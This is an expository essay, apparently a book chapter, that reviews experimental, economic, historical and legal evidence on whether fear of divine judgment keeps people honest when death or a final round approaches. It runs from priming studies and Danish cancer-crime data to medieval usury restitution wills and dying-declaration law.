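If fear of judgment explains the results, it should matter which acts the god punishes. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, tested this with the same games. The researchers had asked players to list what angered their god. One player might name theft and lying, and another missed prayers. Bendixen and colleagues calculated what share of each list concerned harm or benefit to other people, and checked whether that share predicted how the player divided the coins.

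Listing moral offences did not reliably go with fairer play. At four sites, players who listed only moral offences were about five percentage points more likely to give each coin to the stranger instead of themselves, but the data were also compatible with little or no effect. When the die game was between the stranger and a neighbour, the estimated effects were close to zero at almost every site. Counting only offences to do with sharing and exchange led to the same conclusion. Players who rated the god as more knowing or more punishing still tended to play more fairly, and the link was clearer for knowledge.

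This fits poorly with the deterrence account, which requires a judge who cares about the act. Perhaps people who describe a watchful, punishing god are stricter about rules in general, whatever they think the god wants. Bendixen and colleagues suggest that players may not connect a game with cups and dice to anything their god forbids. Some may also think it right to favour a neighbour over a stranger. Bendixen and colleagues also tested whether a god's moral concern matters only when the god also sees and punishes. They found no good evidence that it does, but they probably had too few players to rule it out.

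### Reminding people of religion

People who believe in a punishing god may differ from others in upbringing, wealth or temperament. To control for these differences, researchers pick some participants at random, remind them of religion, and compare them with the rest. Psychologists call these reminders priming.

*Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) describes the best-known example, a 2007 study by Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan. Participants were given ten sets of five words and made a sentence from each set after dropping one word. Half of the sets contained a religious word. Each participant then divided ten dollars with a stranger. Those who had unscrambled the sentences gave $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 for people who had done no word task. In a second experiment, words about secular moral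 authority also raised giving. Even if both results are sound, a reminder that people have duties may be enough to raise giving, without the idea of a judge of the dead.

Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiments with 650 people and a preregistered plan. On average, people who saw religious words gave $4.28, and people who saw neutral words gave $4.49. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that the neutral-word group gave about 45% of its money, whereas comparison groups in earlier experiments had given between 14% and 33%. A reminder of religion might restrain selfish people without making fair people more generous.

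Billingsley and colleagues answered this objection by making selfishness easier. In one of their two online experiments, two players each had 50 cents, and one of them had another 50 cents to keep or share. That player could also take up to 50 cents from the other. People who had seen neutral words took about 5 cents on average, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but people who had seen religious words took 7.5 cents. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is still strong evidence against a useful effect of hidden religious words. The words worked no better on religious participants.

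An open reminder of God did slightly better. Billingsley and colleagues asked some people to write about their beliefs and feelings about God. Religious participants who did this gave about 0.2 standard deviations more in each experiment. Neither result was conclusive alone, but the researchers think the two together support a small effect. People who have just written about God may also guess what the experiment is about and try to look generous.

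#### The dispute over publication bias

In 2016, Shariff and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 92 experiments with religious reminders. In the 25 that measured generosity, cooperation or similar behaviour, reminders increased that behaviour by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Given the spread of gifts in Gomes and McCullough's experiment, that would be about 95 cents out of ten dollars. A correction for unpublished studies reduced the estimate to 0.18. Reminders seemed to have no effect on people who weren't religious.

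The dispute is about whether that correction was large enough. Suppose twenty teams each run a small study of a reminder that does nothing. One is likely to find a large difference by luck. If only that team publishes, anyone who summarises the published work will conclude that the reminder works. A typical sign of this is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. One correction method fits a line to this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

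Michiel van Elk and colleagues applied that method to the 2016 data in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications* and concluded that publication bias alone could account for the effect. A different correction still left an effect. Neither result is clearly right. Billingsley and colleagues say that the line-fitting method tends to overcorrect, and Nichols, Lang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* that it can be unreliable when the true effect is small or the studies differ widely.

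Preregistered experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers commit to an analysis before they know the result. Billingsley and colleagues combined the three that had tested hidden religious words in the dictator game and found an average effect of −0.07, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. These three experiments are better evidence than the larger collection of older studies, but they came from overlapping teams, so an independent replication would be valuable.

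The most recent summary seems more favourable. Ruberto (2024), in *Divine Prosociality*, combined 39 dictator-game experiments with 11,724 participants in total. The 19 that used reminders had an average effect of 0.243. A test for publication bias found none, though a single test does not rule it out. About 87% of the variation among those 19 results came from differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular reminder.

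In Ruberto's figures, people who were religious or had received a religious reminder gave 33.0% of their money on average, while the comparison groups gave 28.6%. Most of what people gave to strangers who couldn't repay them therefore had an explanation other than religion or religious reminders.

#### Reminders outside the usual laboratory

In many of their field games, Lang and colleagues reminded some participants of a god by having them play inside a temple, or beside a religious object or picture. In the games with distant believers, reminders of the moralizing god made no difference compared with no reminder. Lang and colleagues point out that people without a reminder were already dividing the coins almost equally, and that everyone saw religion mentioned on the cup labels. People reminded of a local god tended to give distant believers less than people reminded of the moralizing god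 did. Reminders of local gods might turn people's thoughts to their own village, but this difference isn't evidence that moralizing gods improve on ordinary behaviour.

A small experiment in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* suggests that the effect of reminders may depend on the situation. Participants gave significantly more after hearing both that spirits punish people and that the recipient was in need, but neither message had a significant effect alone. The design fits a belief that spirits punish people who refuse to help the needy, but the sample was too small to show whether each message strengthened the other.

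#### Reminders and cheating

Generosity in a dictator game is an imperfect measure of how honest a dying debtor would be, because keeping all ten coins doesn't involve breaking a promise or lying, as denying a debt does. Experiments on cheating are therefore more relevant.

In *Honesty* (2007), Randolph-Seng and Nielsen found that people who had seen religious words cheated less on a later task, even when the words flashed by too quickly to notice. Participants' own religious commitment made no difference, which counts against fear of God as the explanation. If the words worked by reminding people of a judge, they should have had less effect on people who don't believe in one.

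Nichols and colleagues tested 408 students in the United States, Japan and the Czech Republic. In each of 200 trials, dots appeared briefly on a screen and the student said whether the left or right half had more. The answer "right" always paid more, even when it was false, so students could earn money by lying. During the task, each student heard religious music from their own culture, secular music, white noise or nothing.

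Nichols and colleagues found that religious music had no overall effect on cheating. They could not reproduce an earlier finding that it made people who were more religious more honest. However, students who belonged to a religion that matched the music and took part in its rituals did cheat less when they heard it. This agrees with an experiment they describe by Aveyard, in which Middle Eastern participants cheated less on a mathematics test after hearing the Islamic call to prayer, but not after unscrambling religious words. People may need years of practice before a sound brings a rule to mind. If so, the music may work through habit, without any fear of judgment.

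The American students cheated most and the Czech students least. Czechs are far less likely than Americans to belong to a religion. The result is a reason not to assume that more religious countries have more honest citizens, though three groups of students are too few to show that religion makes people dishonest.

### Punishing and forgiving gods

Reminders of religion in general may have little effect because they make some people think of God's anger and others of God's mercy. Thoughts of mercy would raise *r*, the chance of pardon in the deterrence inequality.

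Shariff and Norenzayan (2011), in *Mean Gods Make Good People*, looked for this difference in two groups of Canadian university students. Each student sat alone and added up 20 sets of ten numbers on a computer. The researchers told them that, because of a fault in the program, each answer would appear after a few seconds unless they pressed the space bar. They asked students to press it every time, and counted each failure to press it in time as cheating. This measure would also have counted distracted students as cheats, but such errors would not obviously favour one view of God.

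The students also rated how well words such as "vengeful", "angry", "forgiving" and "kind" described God. Among the 61 students in the first group, believers and unbelievers both cheated on about 11 of the 20 sums, but students who saw God as more punishing and less loving cheated less.

In that group, the students had rated God after the test, so those who cheated might have rated God as kinder to excuse themselves. Shariff and Norenzayan therefore had a second group, of 39 students, rate God online before coming to the laboratory, with the questions mixed in among many unrelated ones. They found the same pattern. They subtracted each student's average rating of God as loving from the average rating of God as punishing. For each one-point increase in this difference, students cheated on about 1.3 fewer sums. The result held after they allowed for conscientiousness, religious affiliation,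 ethnicity and sex.

These samples are very small, and they include unbelievers, whom the researchers asked to describe their culture's idea of God. An atheist who calls the Christian God vengeful has no reason to fear him. If fear explains the result, the link should be stronger among firm believers. It did appear stronger among them, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

Amber DeBono and her colleagues later tested the same idea with reminders. They reported that reminding people of a forgiving God increased unethical behaviour, while reminding them of a punishing God did not. This comes closer to testing *r* than a survey can, because the researchers changed what people were thinking about. The result also suggests that hope of pardon may be easier to strengthen than fear of punishment.

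Other evidence is less clear. In the coin games of Lang and colleagues, people who thought their god often gave rewards were neither more nor less fair to distant believers. Billingsley and colleagues asked Christians how authoritarian they thought God was, and found no support for the idea that reminders work better on those who see God as punishing, though their data couldn't rule it out. However, the contrast between punishing and forgiving gods matches the one Shariff and Rhemtulla found between belief in hell and belief in heaven across countries. Shariff took part in all of this work except the coin games and the experiments by Billingsley and colleagues, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

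None of these studies distinguishes belief in a god who forgives everyone from belief in one who forgives only those who repent and repay. Someone who believes in the second kind of god may rate him as very forgiving and still expect to lose by cheating. The distinction matters most for deathbed repentance.

### Reminding people of death

Some experiments remind people of death. *The attenuating effect of mortality salience on dishonest behavior* (Schindler, Reinhard and colleagues, 2019) reports two in which people rolled a die under a cup and could earn money by lying about the result. Nobody else saw the roll, but honest reports of a fair die average about 3.5, so a group whose reports average much higher must include liars.

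In two experiments, Schindler and colleagues reminded some participants of death and also brought honesty to mind. They cued honesty with a word-search puzzle in one experiment and by calling the task an "honest game" in the other. In both experiments, participants who received both the death reminder and the honesty cue reported numbers consistent with complete honesty.

The researchers designed these experiments to test terror management theory, not fear of judgment. The theory holds that people cope with the thought of death by trying harder to live up to their culture's values, so a reminder of death should strengthen whichever value is on a person's mind. People cued to think of honesty should lie less after the reminder, but a dying father cued to think of loyalty to family might deny a debt for his children's sake.

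If fear of judgment is the explanation instead, a believer who thinks that God punishes lying should lie less after a reminder of death even without a puzzle about honesty, and the thought of judgment should not affect an atheist. An experimenter could test the two explanations by asking participants about the afterlife well beforehand, then giving the honesty puzzle to only half of them. Fear of judgment would be the better explanation if the reminder of death reduced lying only among people who expected punishment, whether or not they did the puzzle.

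Even a clear result would not show how people behave in a known final period. Students who think about death for a few minutes still expect to live for decades among people who can reward or punish them for what they do. The reminder may draw their attention to punishment after death, but it does not bring that punishment closer. They also have as much use for money as before, whereas a man who knows he will die tonight can do little with money except leave it to someone.

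### The missing last round

None of these experiments measures belief in an afterlife and then compares the last round of a repeated game with earlier rounds. The coin games and die games have no partner who can respond, so they can't show what happens when a partner can no longer respond. Experiments on repeated games show this, but they don't test whether cooperation falls less at the end among people who expect judgment.

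A suitable experiment would combine the two. Some weeks before the game, researchers would ask participants how likely they think judgment after death is (*c*), how severe its punishments are (*S*), and how easily a cheat can obtain pardon (*r*). Separate sets of questions would cover punishment in this life, and karma and rebirth.

Participants would then play the prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs for real money. Half of the pairs would know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. The others would know only that each round has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, which also gives ten rounds on average. Researchers would compare choices in round ten, which is a known final round for the first half but an ordinary round for the others. Only about 39% of the pairs with an uncertain end would get that far, so the researchers could let every pair play ten rounds and reveal afterwards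 which rounds counted for money.

The table gives invented results of the kind that would support the theory.

| Expectation of punishment after death | Cooperation in round ten, end unknown | Cooperation in round ten, end known | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Strong | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

The important figure is the 25-point difference between the two falls. If strong believers cooperated 80% of the time with an unknown end and 40% with a known one, they would be more cooperative than the others in both cases. But their cooperation would fall by 40 points, just as the others' did, so their belief would not have reduced the effect of knowing which round was last. Studies that only test whether religious people are more generous can't detect this difference.

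A player may also cheat in round ten out of revenge, for example if their partner cheated in round eight. The researchers should therefore report separately on pairs who were still cooperating in round nine, because a player from one of these pairs who cheats in round ten is taking advantage of the game ending.

The experiment would need a little over 100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points, even if partners did not influence each other. Detecting a difference of 10 points, which is more in line with the small effects found so far, would require more than 650 people in each group. Researchers can't assign belief at random, so they would have to control for age, income and general trust in other people. They could remind randomly chosen participants of judgment just before round ten, but past results with such reminders give little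 reason to expect much effect.

The players would also leave the laboratory alive, so a believer who cheated in round ten could still repent and give the money away. To study people who are running out of time to do this, researchers have to find those who are old, seriously ill or awaiting execution.

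## How people behave when death is near

### Crime after a cancer diagnosis

A cancer diagnosis can suddenly shorten the time a person expects to live. If people behave well mainly because of later consequences, some should behave worse after such a diagnosis. The economists Steffen Andersen, Elin Colmsjö, Gianpaolo Parise and Kim Peijnenburg tested this in *Breaking bad* (2026) by linking Danish health records to criminal records.

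People who get cancer may differ in many ways from people who never do, so the researchers compared patients only with people who would get cancer later. Suppose two men of 48 both develop cancer, one in 2000 and the other in 2006. Until 2006, the second man's record suggests what the first would have done without a diagnosis. The comparison also allows for age, calendar year and each person's lasting traits. It assumes that the timing of the diagnosis is more or less random, and crime rates in the two groups ran parallel in the years before diagnosis.

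*The hidden social costs of cancer* (American Economic Association, 2026) covers 368,317 people diagnosed with cancer between 1980 and 2018. On average, the diagnosis raised a person's chance of committing a crime in a given year by 0.10 percentage points, or 14%, from a base of 0.69%. Among 1,000 patients, about eight would offend each year instead of seven.

The rise took time to appear. An earlier version by Andersen, Parise and Peijnenburg (2021), with a slightly smaller sample, gives estimates for each year. The table shows changes in the yearly chance of committing a crime, in percentage points. Economic crimes are crimes probably committed for money, such as theft or drug dealing.

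| Years since diagnosis | Patient, all crimes | Patient, economic crimes | Patient's partner, all crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.14 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| 2 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 5 | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| 10 | +0.20 | +0.13 | +0.07 |

Some of the offenders were new to crime. The yearly chance of a first conviction rose by about 10%, and people who already had a record, or later got one, offended about 8% more often.

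#### Lost income

Danish taxpayers fund cancer treatment, so patients were not stealing to pay hospital bills. But many lost earnings. Among people whose income fell in the six years after diagnosis, the probability of committing a crime rose by about 0.10 percentage points. Among the rest, it rose by 0.02 points, which could be chance. Homeowners, who had property to draw on, did not commit more crimes after diagnosis.

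The partners' crimes also suggest that money mattered. A healthy husband or wife has lost household income but no life expectancy of their own, yet partners' crime rose by 0.05 points on average. Single people accounted for most of the rise among patients. Andersen and colleagues suggest that in couples the healthy partner commits the crime.

The best evidence that lost income explains the crime comes from Denmark's 2007 merger of 271 municipalities into 98, which left some residents under a council less generous to cancer patients. For them, the effect of cancer on crime was more than twice as large, at about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.07. The merger changed their benefits but not how long they could expect to live.

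Bad news about someone else's health may have a similar effect. Andersen and colleagues cite research in which men became more likely to commit a crime after the birth of a child with Down syndrome, a heart malformation or a low birth weight. These fathers were not dying either. *Crime and Circumstance*, which examines the same kind of shock, suggests that it can weaken a man's ties to his family, job or community. Cancer could also weaken those ties, regardless of its effect on a patient's income.

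#### A shorter future

The other explanation is the final-period problem. Suppose a man would gain 10 now from a fraud but face a penalty of 20 in five years if he is still alive. If he has a 95% chance of living that long, his expected penalty is 19, so he stays honest. If he has a 40% chance, his expected penalty is only 8, which is less than his gain, so he commits the fraud.

To test this, Andersen and colleagues estimated how much each diagnosis had reduced the patient's chance of living another five years, based on the type of cancer, the period, and the patient's age, sex and marital status. They split the patients into two halves by the size of this reduction. In the long run, only the half with the larger reduction committed more crime. The more dangerous cancers also reduced earnings more, but the result held after the researchers accounted for income.

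This is evidence that having less time to live makes some people behave worse, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The largest increases came between five and ten years after diagnosis, among people who had survived that long. A woman who is alive eight years after being diagnosed with a dangerous cancer may have a better outlook than she had at diagnosis. In the year of diagnosis, when many patients must have thought death was close, crime fell, and it fell most among those with the worst odds. Surgery, chemotherapy and sick pay probably account for most of that fall. Fear of judgment could have contributed, but the records can't show whether it did.

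The researchers also tested whether cancer makes people more willing to take risks. They matched the records to earlier laboratory experiments on risk-taking and found no sign that it does, but the matched data contained only 38 observations.

The main results are based on convictions, so they might only show that patients became easier to catch. Andersen and colleagues found no link between having had cancer and how long an offender stayed free before the police caught him, which is evidence against that explanation. The study has a more serious limitation as evidence about last acts, because it covers people aged 18 to 62, most of whom were not on their deathbeds when they offended. The most common crime in Denmark is shoplifting, and a denied debt or a false dying declaration (a statement about the cause of one's own death) would hardly ever appear in such data.

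#### Where religion would come in

Andersen and colleagues did not test whether religious patients behaved differently. Their online appendix, *For Online Publication* (2025), compares the income, wealth, marriage, education and earlier crime of people diagnosed early and late, but not their religious belief.

A diagnosis should make punishment by a court less of a threat to a believer, but it also brings punishment after death closer. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, an expected loss of 25 counts for only 5.7 when it is fifty years away, but for 21.6 when it is five years away. A gain of 10 would therefore tempt a young believer before the diagnosis but not after it. The Danish average could combine a larger rise among people who expect no judgment with no rise, or even a fall, among people who do. Denmark is not a very religious country, so few of the people studied may have expected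 judgment.

### Wills that gave back interest

Medieval moneylenders left more direct evidence of this fear, because some used their wills to return the interest they had charged. The Church called such interest usury, which, as Nelson (1947) explains in *The Usurer and the Merchant Prince*, meant profit that a lender demanded, or secretly hoped for, on a loan. An investor could lawfully profit from a partnership in which he shared the risk, but a lender who had taken interest owed it back. One medieval theologian whom Nelson quotes said that a lender who returned it was paying a debt, not conferring a benefit.

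The clearest counts come from Kotor, a trading port on the Adriatic in what is now Montenegro. Živković (2015), in *Sentio me grauatum de malo ablato*, examined the 74 wills that survive there from 1326 to 1337. Twenty of them, or 27%, leave money to make up for ill-gotten gains, a phrase that usually meant usury but also covered extortion, embezzlement and gambling. Živković says these bequests ranged from 2 to 200 perpers, the local money of account, though one will she quotes leaves 400 to widows, orphans and the poor. One testator thought 100 perpers enough to send a man on a pilgrimage or to marry off two orphan girls.

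A few of these testators describe their state of mind. Paulus Dabronis, who was ill and afraid of dying suddenly, left 30 perpers to the building works of the local cathedral for ill-gotten gains, "if I had any". Marinus Boliçe made gifts to churches, orphans and the poor, and said he felt that all of it came from wrongful gains.

In nearby Dubrovnik, such bequests became more common during the Black Death. Živković cites research by Gordan Ravančić, who found them in 21% of wills from 1348 and 1349, compared with 6.5% in earlier periods. The rise is what one would expect if approaching death made people more anxious to repay. But many people made their wills when ill even in normal times, so the comparison is not simply between healthy testators and dying ones. The plague also killed heirs, which left some testators with fewer relatives to provide for, and it may have changed which people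 made wills.

In *Violated Balances and Reconstructed Salvation*, Rapetti finds merchants, artisans, public officials and women among the lenders who returned usury in thirteenth-century Venetian wills, often in large amounts. But according to Harvard University's *Restitution for Salvation*, bankers' wills did not always order repayment in the thirteenth century, and fewer did so by the middle of the fourteenth.

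#### The two wills of Manuele Zaccaria

The title of Francesco Galassi's study of usury and restitution among Genoa's merchants, *Buying a passport to heaven* (1992), presents repayment as a purchase. The wills of the Genoese merchant Manuele Zaccaria show how hard it can be to tell what a testator thought he was buying. Zaccaria and his brother Benedetto grew rich after the Byzantine emperor granted them the town of Phocaea, whose mines produced alum for fixing textile dyes. *The two wills of Manuele Zaccaria* (Bezzina, 2019) compares a will he made in 1271, probably in his mid-thirties, with another from 1294.

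In his first will, he left 300 lire for his soul, at a time when Genoese aristocrats normally left religious institutions no more than 100 to 150. In his second, he left 2,000, as much as the dowries he provided for two of his daughters. Most of it was to fund regular relief for the city's poor, who would also receive a large share of his estate if his male line died out.

This looks like a fear of judgment that grew with age. Bezzina thinks Manuele may have been repenting of past actions, and notes that generous gifts to the poor were a common way to atone for usury. But Manuele never mentions ill-gotten gains in the will. He also doesn't seem to have been ill, since he made the will in the archbishop's palace and still expected to travel. He was probably much richer by 1294, and Bezzina points out that such a gift also advertised the family's standing. He still arranged for his family's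 towered houses to pass to male relatives.

Manuele's first will suggests that not every testament was motivated by piety. He made it ten days after agreeing to marry his daughter to the son of one of Genoa's two rulers. Bezzina argues that he was mainly trying to keep his fortune from passing to his new in-laws if he died.

#### Why the lenders repaid

The Church gave usurers worldly reasons to repay as well as spiritual ones. Živković describes how a series of Church councils threatened them with excommunication, refused them absolution and Christian burial, and declared their wills invalid. Being refused absolution would frighten only a believer, but an invalid will endangered the heirs' inheritance whatever the dead man had believed, and a family could be ashamed of a refused burial without fearing hell.

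The Kotor lenders left bequests to churches, the poor and other pious causes, on the ground that they could no longer identify the borrowers they had overcharged. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they mainly wanted to protect their heirs from lawsuits, because those borrowers were the people most likely to sue. But a bequest of any kind may have helped to satisfy a bishop who could challenge the will.

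Reputation is a weaker explanation for wills that admit wrongdoing, because a merchant who wanted admiration could have endowed a chapel without saying where the money came from, as Manuele may have done. Still, the admission would have caused little embarrassment if neighbours regarded it as a standard phrase. Rapetti suggests another social motive, that repayment reconciled the lender with his community by putting illicit gains to use for the common good.

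Pressure from confessors is harder to rule out. Confessors had manuals on wrongful gains and could question a sick man about his business. In Kotor, an abbot named Vita was confessor or executor for several of these testators, who left gifts to his church and money for his prayers. A man named Bogdan, who said he felt remorse for ill-gotten gains, left Vita's church a vineyard, and Vita helped deliver the will to the judge and notary. The city's law also gave married men a reason to overstate their dishonest gains, because they could leave at most a quarter of their property for their souls unless they swore that more than a quarter had been gained dishonestly.

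By Živković's count, however, only four of the twenty wills don't mention a confessor, and those four include the three largest sums, of 400, 200 and 200 perpers. A confessor may have advised these men without being mentioned, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that confessors extracted the biggest payments. A confessor's questions would also have had much less force with a man who didn't expect to be judged after death. Fear of judgment and pressure from the Church probably worked together, and the wills can't show how much each contributed.

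#### A lifetime of lending first

Whatever frightened these lenders as death approached had not stopped them from lending earlier. In Kotor, loans normally carried interest of 12% to 15%. A man who kept 100 perpers out on loan at 15% for thirty years would have collected 450 perpers in interest. If he then left 200 to the poor, he would have given away less than half of that interest, after having had the use of all of it. His borrowers might get nothing.

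The Church sometimes made this bargain easier. According to Harvard University, a document from early fourteenth-century Padua allowed a usurer to save his soul by repaying only part of his gains, if the bishop approved, on terms set by his confessor. This leniency encouraged people who couldn't afford to return everything to repay some of it. It also gave a young lender reason to expect that he could be pardoned later without repaying in full.

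In a Dominican friar's 1558 life of Osanna, a holy woman of Kotor, a dead merchant tells her that he is suffering the harshest punishment in purgatory for buying cheap and selling dear. His bequests to churches and the poor did little for him because the money had never really been his. He asks that his widow give a quarter of her own dowry to the poor and pay for masses. A merchant who took this story seriously would have wanted to trade more honestly, because repayment alone wouldn't spare him.

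A few lenders repaid their borrowers while still alive instead of leaving it to a will. Harvard University describes a fifteenth-century account book in which Francesco di Giuliano de' Medici, from a minor branch of the Florentine family, lists repayments to people he and his father had lent to at interest. Lending had been a small part of their business, so he could afford to repay thoroughly, while a full-time banker who did the same might have left his children with nothing.

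Restitution in a will costs the testator little, because he can't use the money after he dies, and his heirs pay instead. These wills are therefore weak evidence of generosity, but they are more interesting as evidence of fear. A lender who returned interest at his children's expense faced much the same choice as the dying parent who could deny a debt for his children's sake, and he chose to repay. If he loved his children and no confessor or court was forcing him, he must have thought that something important still depended on repaying.

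### When the expected judge rewards killing

Belief in judgment after death gives people a reason to do whatever they think the judge wants. If they think he rewards those who die fighting his enemies, it can encourage violence. The threat of legal punishment also can't deter someone who plans to die in an attack, because police and courts can't punish him once he is dead.

Karimi (2023), in *The Punishment of the Grave*, argues that fear of punishment can attract people to martyrdom as much as hope of paradise does. In Islamic tradition, two angels question the dead person in the tomb, and the grave then closes in on sinners, sometimes for minor offences, and crushes their ribs. Karimi cites an ethnographic study of devout Egyptians in which fear of the grave discouraged immoral conduct, as the deterrence theory would predict. But tradition exempts martyrs from this punishment, so a man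 convinced his sins have already condemned him may see a violent death as a way out.

The deterrence model can represent the appeal of martyrdom to people who feel guilty. Suppose a man is certain of judgment, believes his past sins carry a punishment of 1,000 units, and thinks he has a 60% chance of pardon if he repents. His expected punishment is then 400. If he believes that martyrdom cancels the whole punishment, dying in an attack reduces his expected punishment by 400, before he counts any reward. If he were 95% confident of pardon through repentance, the reduction would be only 50. On this reasoning, preachers who make ordinary forgiveness sound nearly impossible also make martyrdom more attractive to people who feel guilty.

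*Escaping Atonement in Sunni Islam* similarly argues that ordinary repentance requires a series of difficult steps, which a sinner can bypass by dying in holy war. Many Muslim authorities deny that a suicide attack on civilians counts as martyrdom. Tradition also includes peaceful exemptions from the punishment of the grave. Karimi lists reciting a particular chapter of the Qur'an every night, dying in a fire or by drowning, and dying on a Friday. Fear of the punishment therefore doesn't lead to violence unless someone persuades the sinner that killing is the way to escape it.

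Karimi finds jihadists who named fear of the grave as a reason for fighting, but concedes that the evidence is limited. Organisations that want recruits often publicise such statements, and Karimi acknowledges that some leaders may exploit the belief cynically. There is also no comparison group to show whether attackers fear the grave more than the many Muslims who share the belief and never hurt anyone.

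#### Prayer, worship and support for attacks

In four studies published in 2009 as *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks*, Jeremy Ginges, Ian Hansen and Ara Norenzayan set out to separate devotion to God from attachment to a religious community. They measured devotion by frequency of prayer and attachment by attendance at worship.

In two surveys of Palestinians, people who prayed more were no more likely to support suicide attacks, but people who attended services more often were. An experiment that prompted some Israeli settlers to think about prayer or worship had similar results. In a survey of followers of six religions in six countries, people who regularly attended services were more likely to combine a willingness to die for their god with hostility to outsiders, while regular prayer made no difference.

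This suggests that loyalty to a group matters more than private devotion. A person who dies for his group has a stake in something that will outlive him, whether or not he believes in an afterlife. In *Dying to Win*, Pape also questions whether Islamic fundamentalism is the main cause of suicide attacks. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, a largely secular movement, carried out many of them.

Liddle, Machluf and Shackelford (2010), in *Understanding suicide terrorism*, accept the evidence about group loyalty but argue that Ginges and his colleagues did not properly test religious belief. Their criticism seems right about belief in the afterlife. A woman who prays five times a day may believe that God rewards martyrs, or that he sends murderers to hell. If some people who pray often hold the first belief and others the second, the two effects could cancel out, and prayer would appear to make no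 difference. Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan (2010) defended their position in *Religious Belief, Coalitional Commitment, and Support for Suicide Attacks*.

Researchers could test this by asking people what they think happens to someone who dies in an attack on civilians, as well as how often they pray and worship. Such surveys would still measure opinion, not behavior. Respondents give up nothing by saying they support an attack, and very few supporters ever carry one out. The existing studies therefore leave it uncertain how much the promise of an afterlife motivates attackers, but they give good reason to doubt that religious devotion in general makes people support attacks.

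### Linking a diagnosis to belief

The Danish study and the medieval wills each provide only part of the evidence needed for a good test. The Danish records show when people learned their lives might be short, but not what they believed. The wills give some evidence of belief, but few show how the same person behaved when death seemed far away.

A better study would ask many healthy people about judgment after death, before any diagnosis can change what they believe, and then follow them through medical records. It could use the questions proposed for the repeated-game experiment and add one on whether pardon requires repayment. Denmark records who belongs to its national church, but many members don't expect any judgment, so membership records can't replace the questions.

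Researchers would then compare patients with people who held the same beliefs and received a diagnosis later, as Andersen and his colleagues did. They would also need to record attendance at worship, because a congregation may bring a sick member meals or money, which reduces his need to steal, and may notice if he misbehaves. The fairest comparison would be between people who worship equally often but differ in whether they expect punishment after death.

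A further test is to compare patients who lost the same share of their income but have different survival odds. Those with worse odds should behave worse if they expect no judgment. Those who do expect judgment should behave less badly, or even better than before. If believers behave better after a diagnosis regardless of their prognosis, the more likely explanation is support from their congregation.

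Criminal convictions are too rare for comparing believers with other patients. Even if half of the 357,043 patients in the 2021 sample had been believers, the uncertainty in the estimates implies that researchers could have reliably detected a gap between the two groups only if it was at least about 0.11 percentage points. That is larger than the average effect of cancer. Detecting a gap half that size would require about 1.4 million patients, and surveys of belief rarely reach more than a few thousand people.

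Such a study should therefore measure more common acts that a dying person can still choose, such as repaying a private loan, correcting an old tax return or telling an insurer the truth. It could also compare the same person's wills from before and after a diagnosis. If a lender had left everything to his children and then, after his diagnosis, set money aside for people he had overcharged, the change would be good evidence that the approach of death had changed his mind. If patients who expected judgment made such changes more often than equally sick patients who didn't expect it, and no priest had visited them between the two wills, fear of that judgment would be the most likely reason.

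## What courts have assumed about the words of the dying

Courts in England, and in countries that adopted English law, have long let juries hear what a murder victim said about the killing shortly before death. Judges justified this partly by assuming that nobody who expects to face God within hours will lie. A few judges therefore rejected the last words of people who they thought did not expect to be judged after death.

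The victim's words need a special exception because they are hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a witness repeats to prove that it is true. Suppose a stabbed man tells his neighbour that his cousin did it, and then dies. The neighbour can testify that she found him bleeding, but the rule against hearsay would normally stop her from repeating the accusation. The cousin's lawyer can't question the dead man about how dark the street was, or whether he and his cousin had quarrelled over money.

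Dying declarations are an exception to this rule. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Aboriginal Dying Declarations* lists the common law conditions. The statement must concern the cause of the speaker's death, and the trial must be for the speaker's murder or manslaughter. The speaker must have had a "settled hopeless expectation of death" and must have been someone who could have testified if still alive.

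### Two reasons to believe a dying witness

In the English murder case *R v Woodcock* (1789), Chief Baron Eyre gave two reasons for trusting a dying person's statements. The person has lost "every hope of this world", and with it every motive to lie. The person also has "the most powerful considerations to speak the truth", which Eyre connected with having to answer soon to God. *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence* (Lau, 2018) quotes a much older version of this argument from Shakespeare's *King John*. The dying Count Melun asks why he would deceive anyone now, "Since I must lose the use of all deceit", and adds that he must live by truth in the next world.

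Eyre's two reasons each concern one side of the deterrence inequality, *g* < *c*(1 − *r*)*S*. The first is that *g*, the value of the lie, falls to nothing as death approaches, and the second is that the expected punishment, *c*(1 − *r*)*S*, is large. Either would be enough to keep a dying person honest. In *R v Osman* (1881), Lord Justice Lush mentioned only the second, saying that the law presumes nobody would go into "the presence of his Maker" with a lie on his lips.

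The presumption that dying people tell the truth ignores the possibility that they might lie and still hope to be forgiven, though judges did require the speaker to believe that death was very close. In September 1888, The Spectator reported a London trial in which the judge had to decide whether the victim had given up all hope. It quoted an earlier ruling that if the speaker expects to die the next day, "that will not do". The strict rule left a liar less time to repent, and it also excluded statements from people who still had worldly hopes.

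#### Oaths and atheists

Eyre considered the dying person's situation equivalent to taking an oath. A witness who swears an oath invites God to punish a lie, but may also go to prison for perjury. A court cannot imprison someone who has died, so if fear of punishment keeps a dying person honest, it must be fear of punishment after death.

The philosopher John Locke had connected honesty with religious belief a century earlier, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He wanted the state to tolerate a wide range of religious opinions but not atheism, because he thought promises, covenants and oaths could have no hold on an atheist. His claim goes well beyond Eyre's. An atheist shopkeeper who breaks his promises will lose customers and may have to pay damages, so he has good worldly reasons to keep them. Locke's argument is more plausible for an atheist on his deathbed, who has no future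 dealings to protect.

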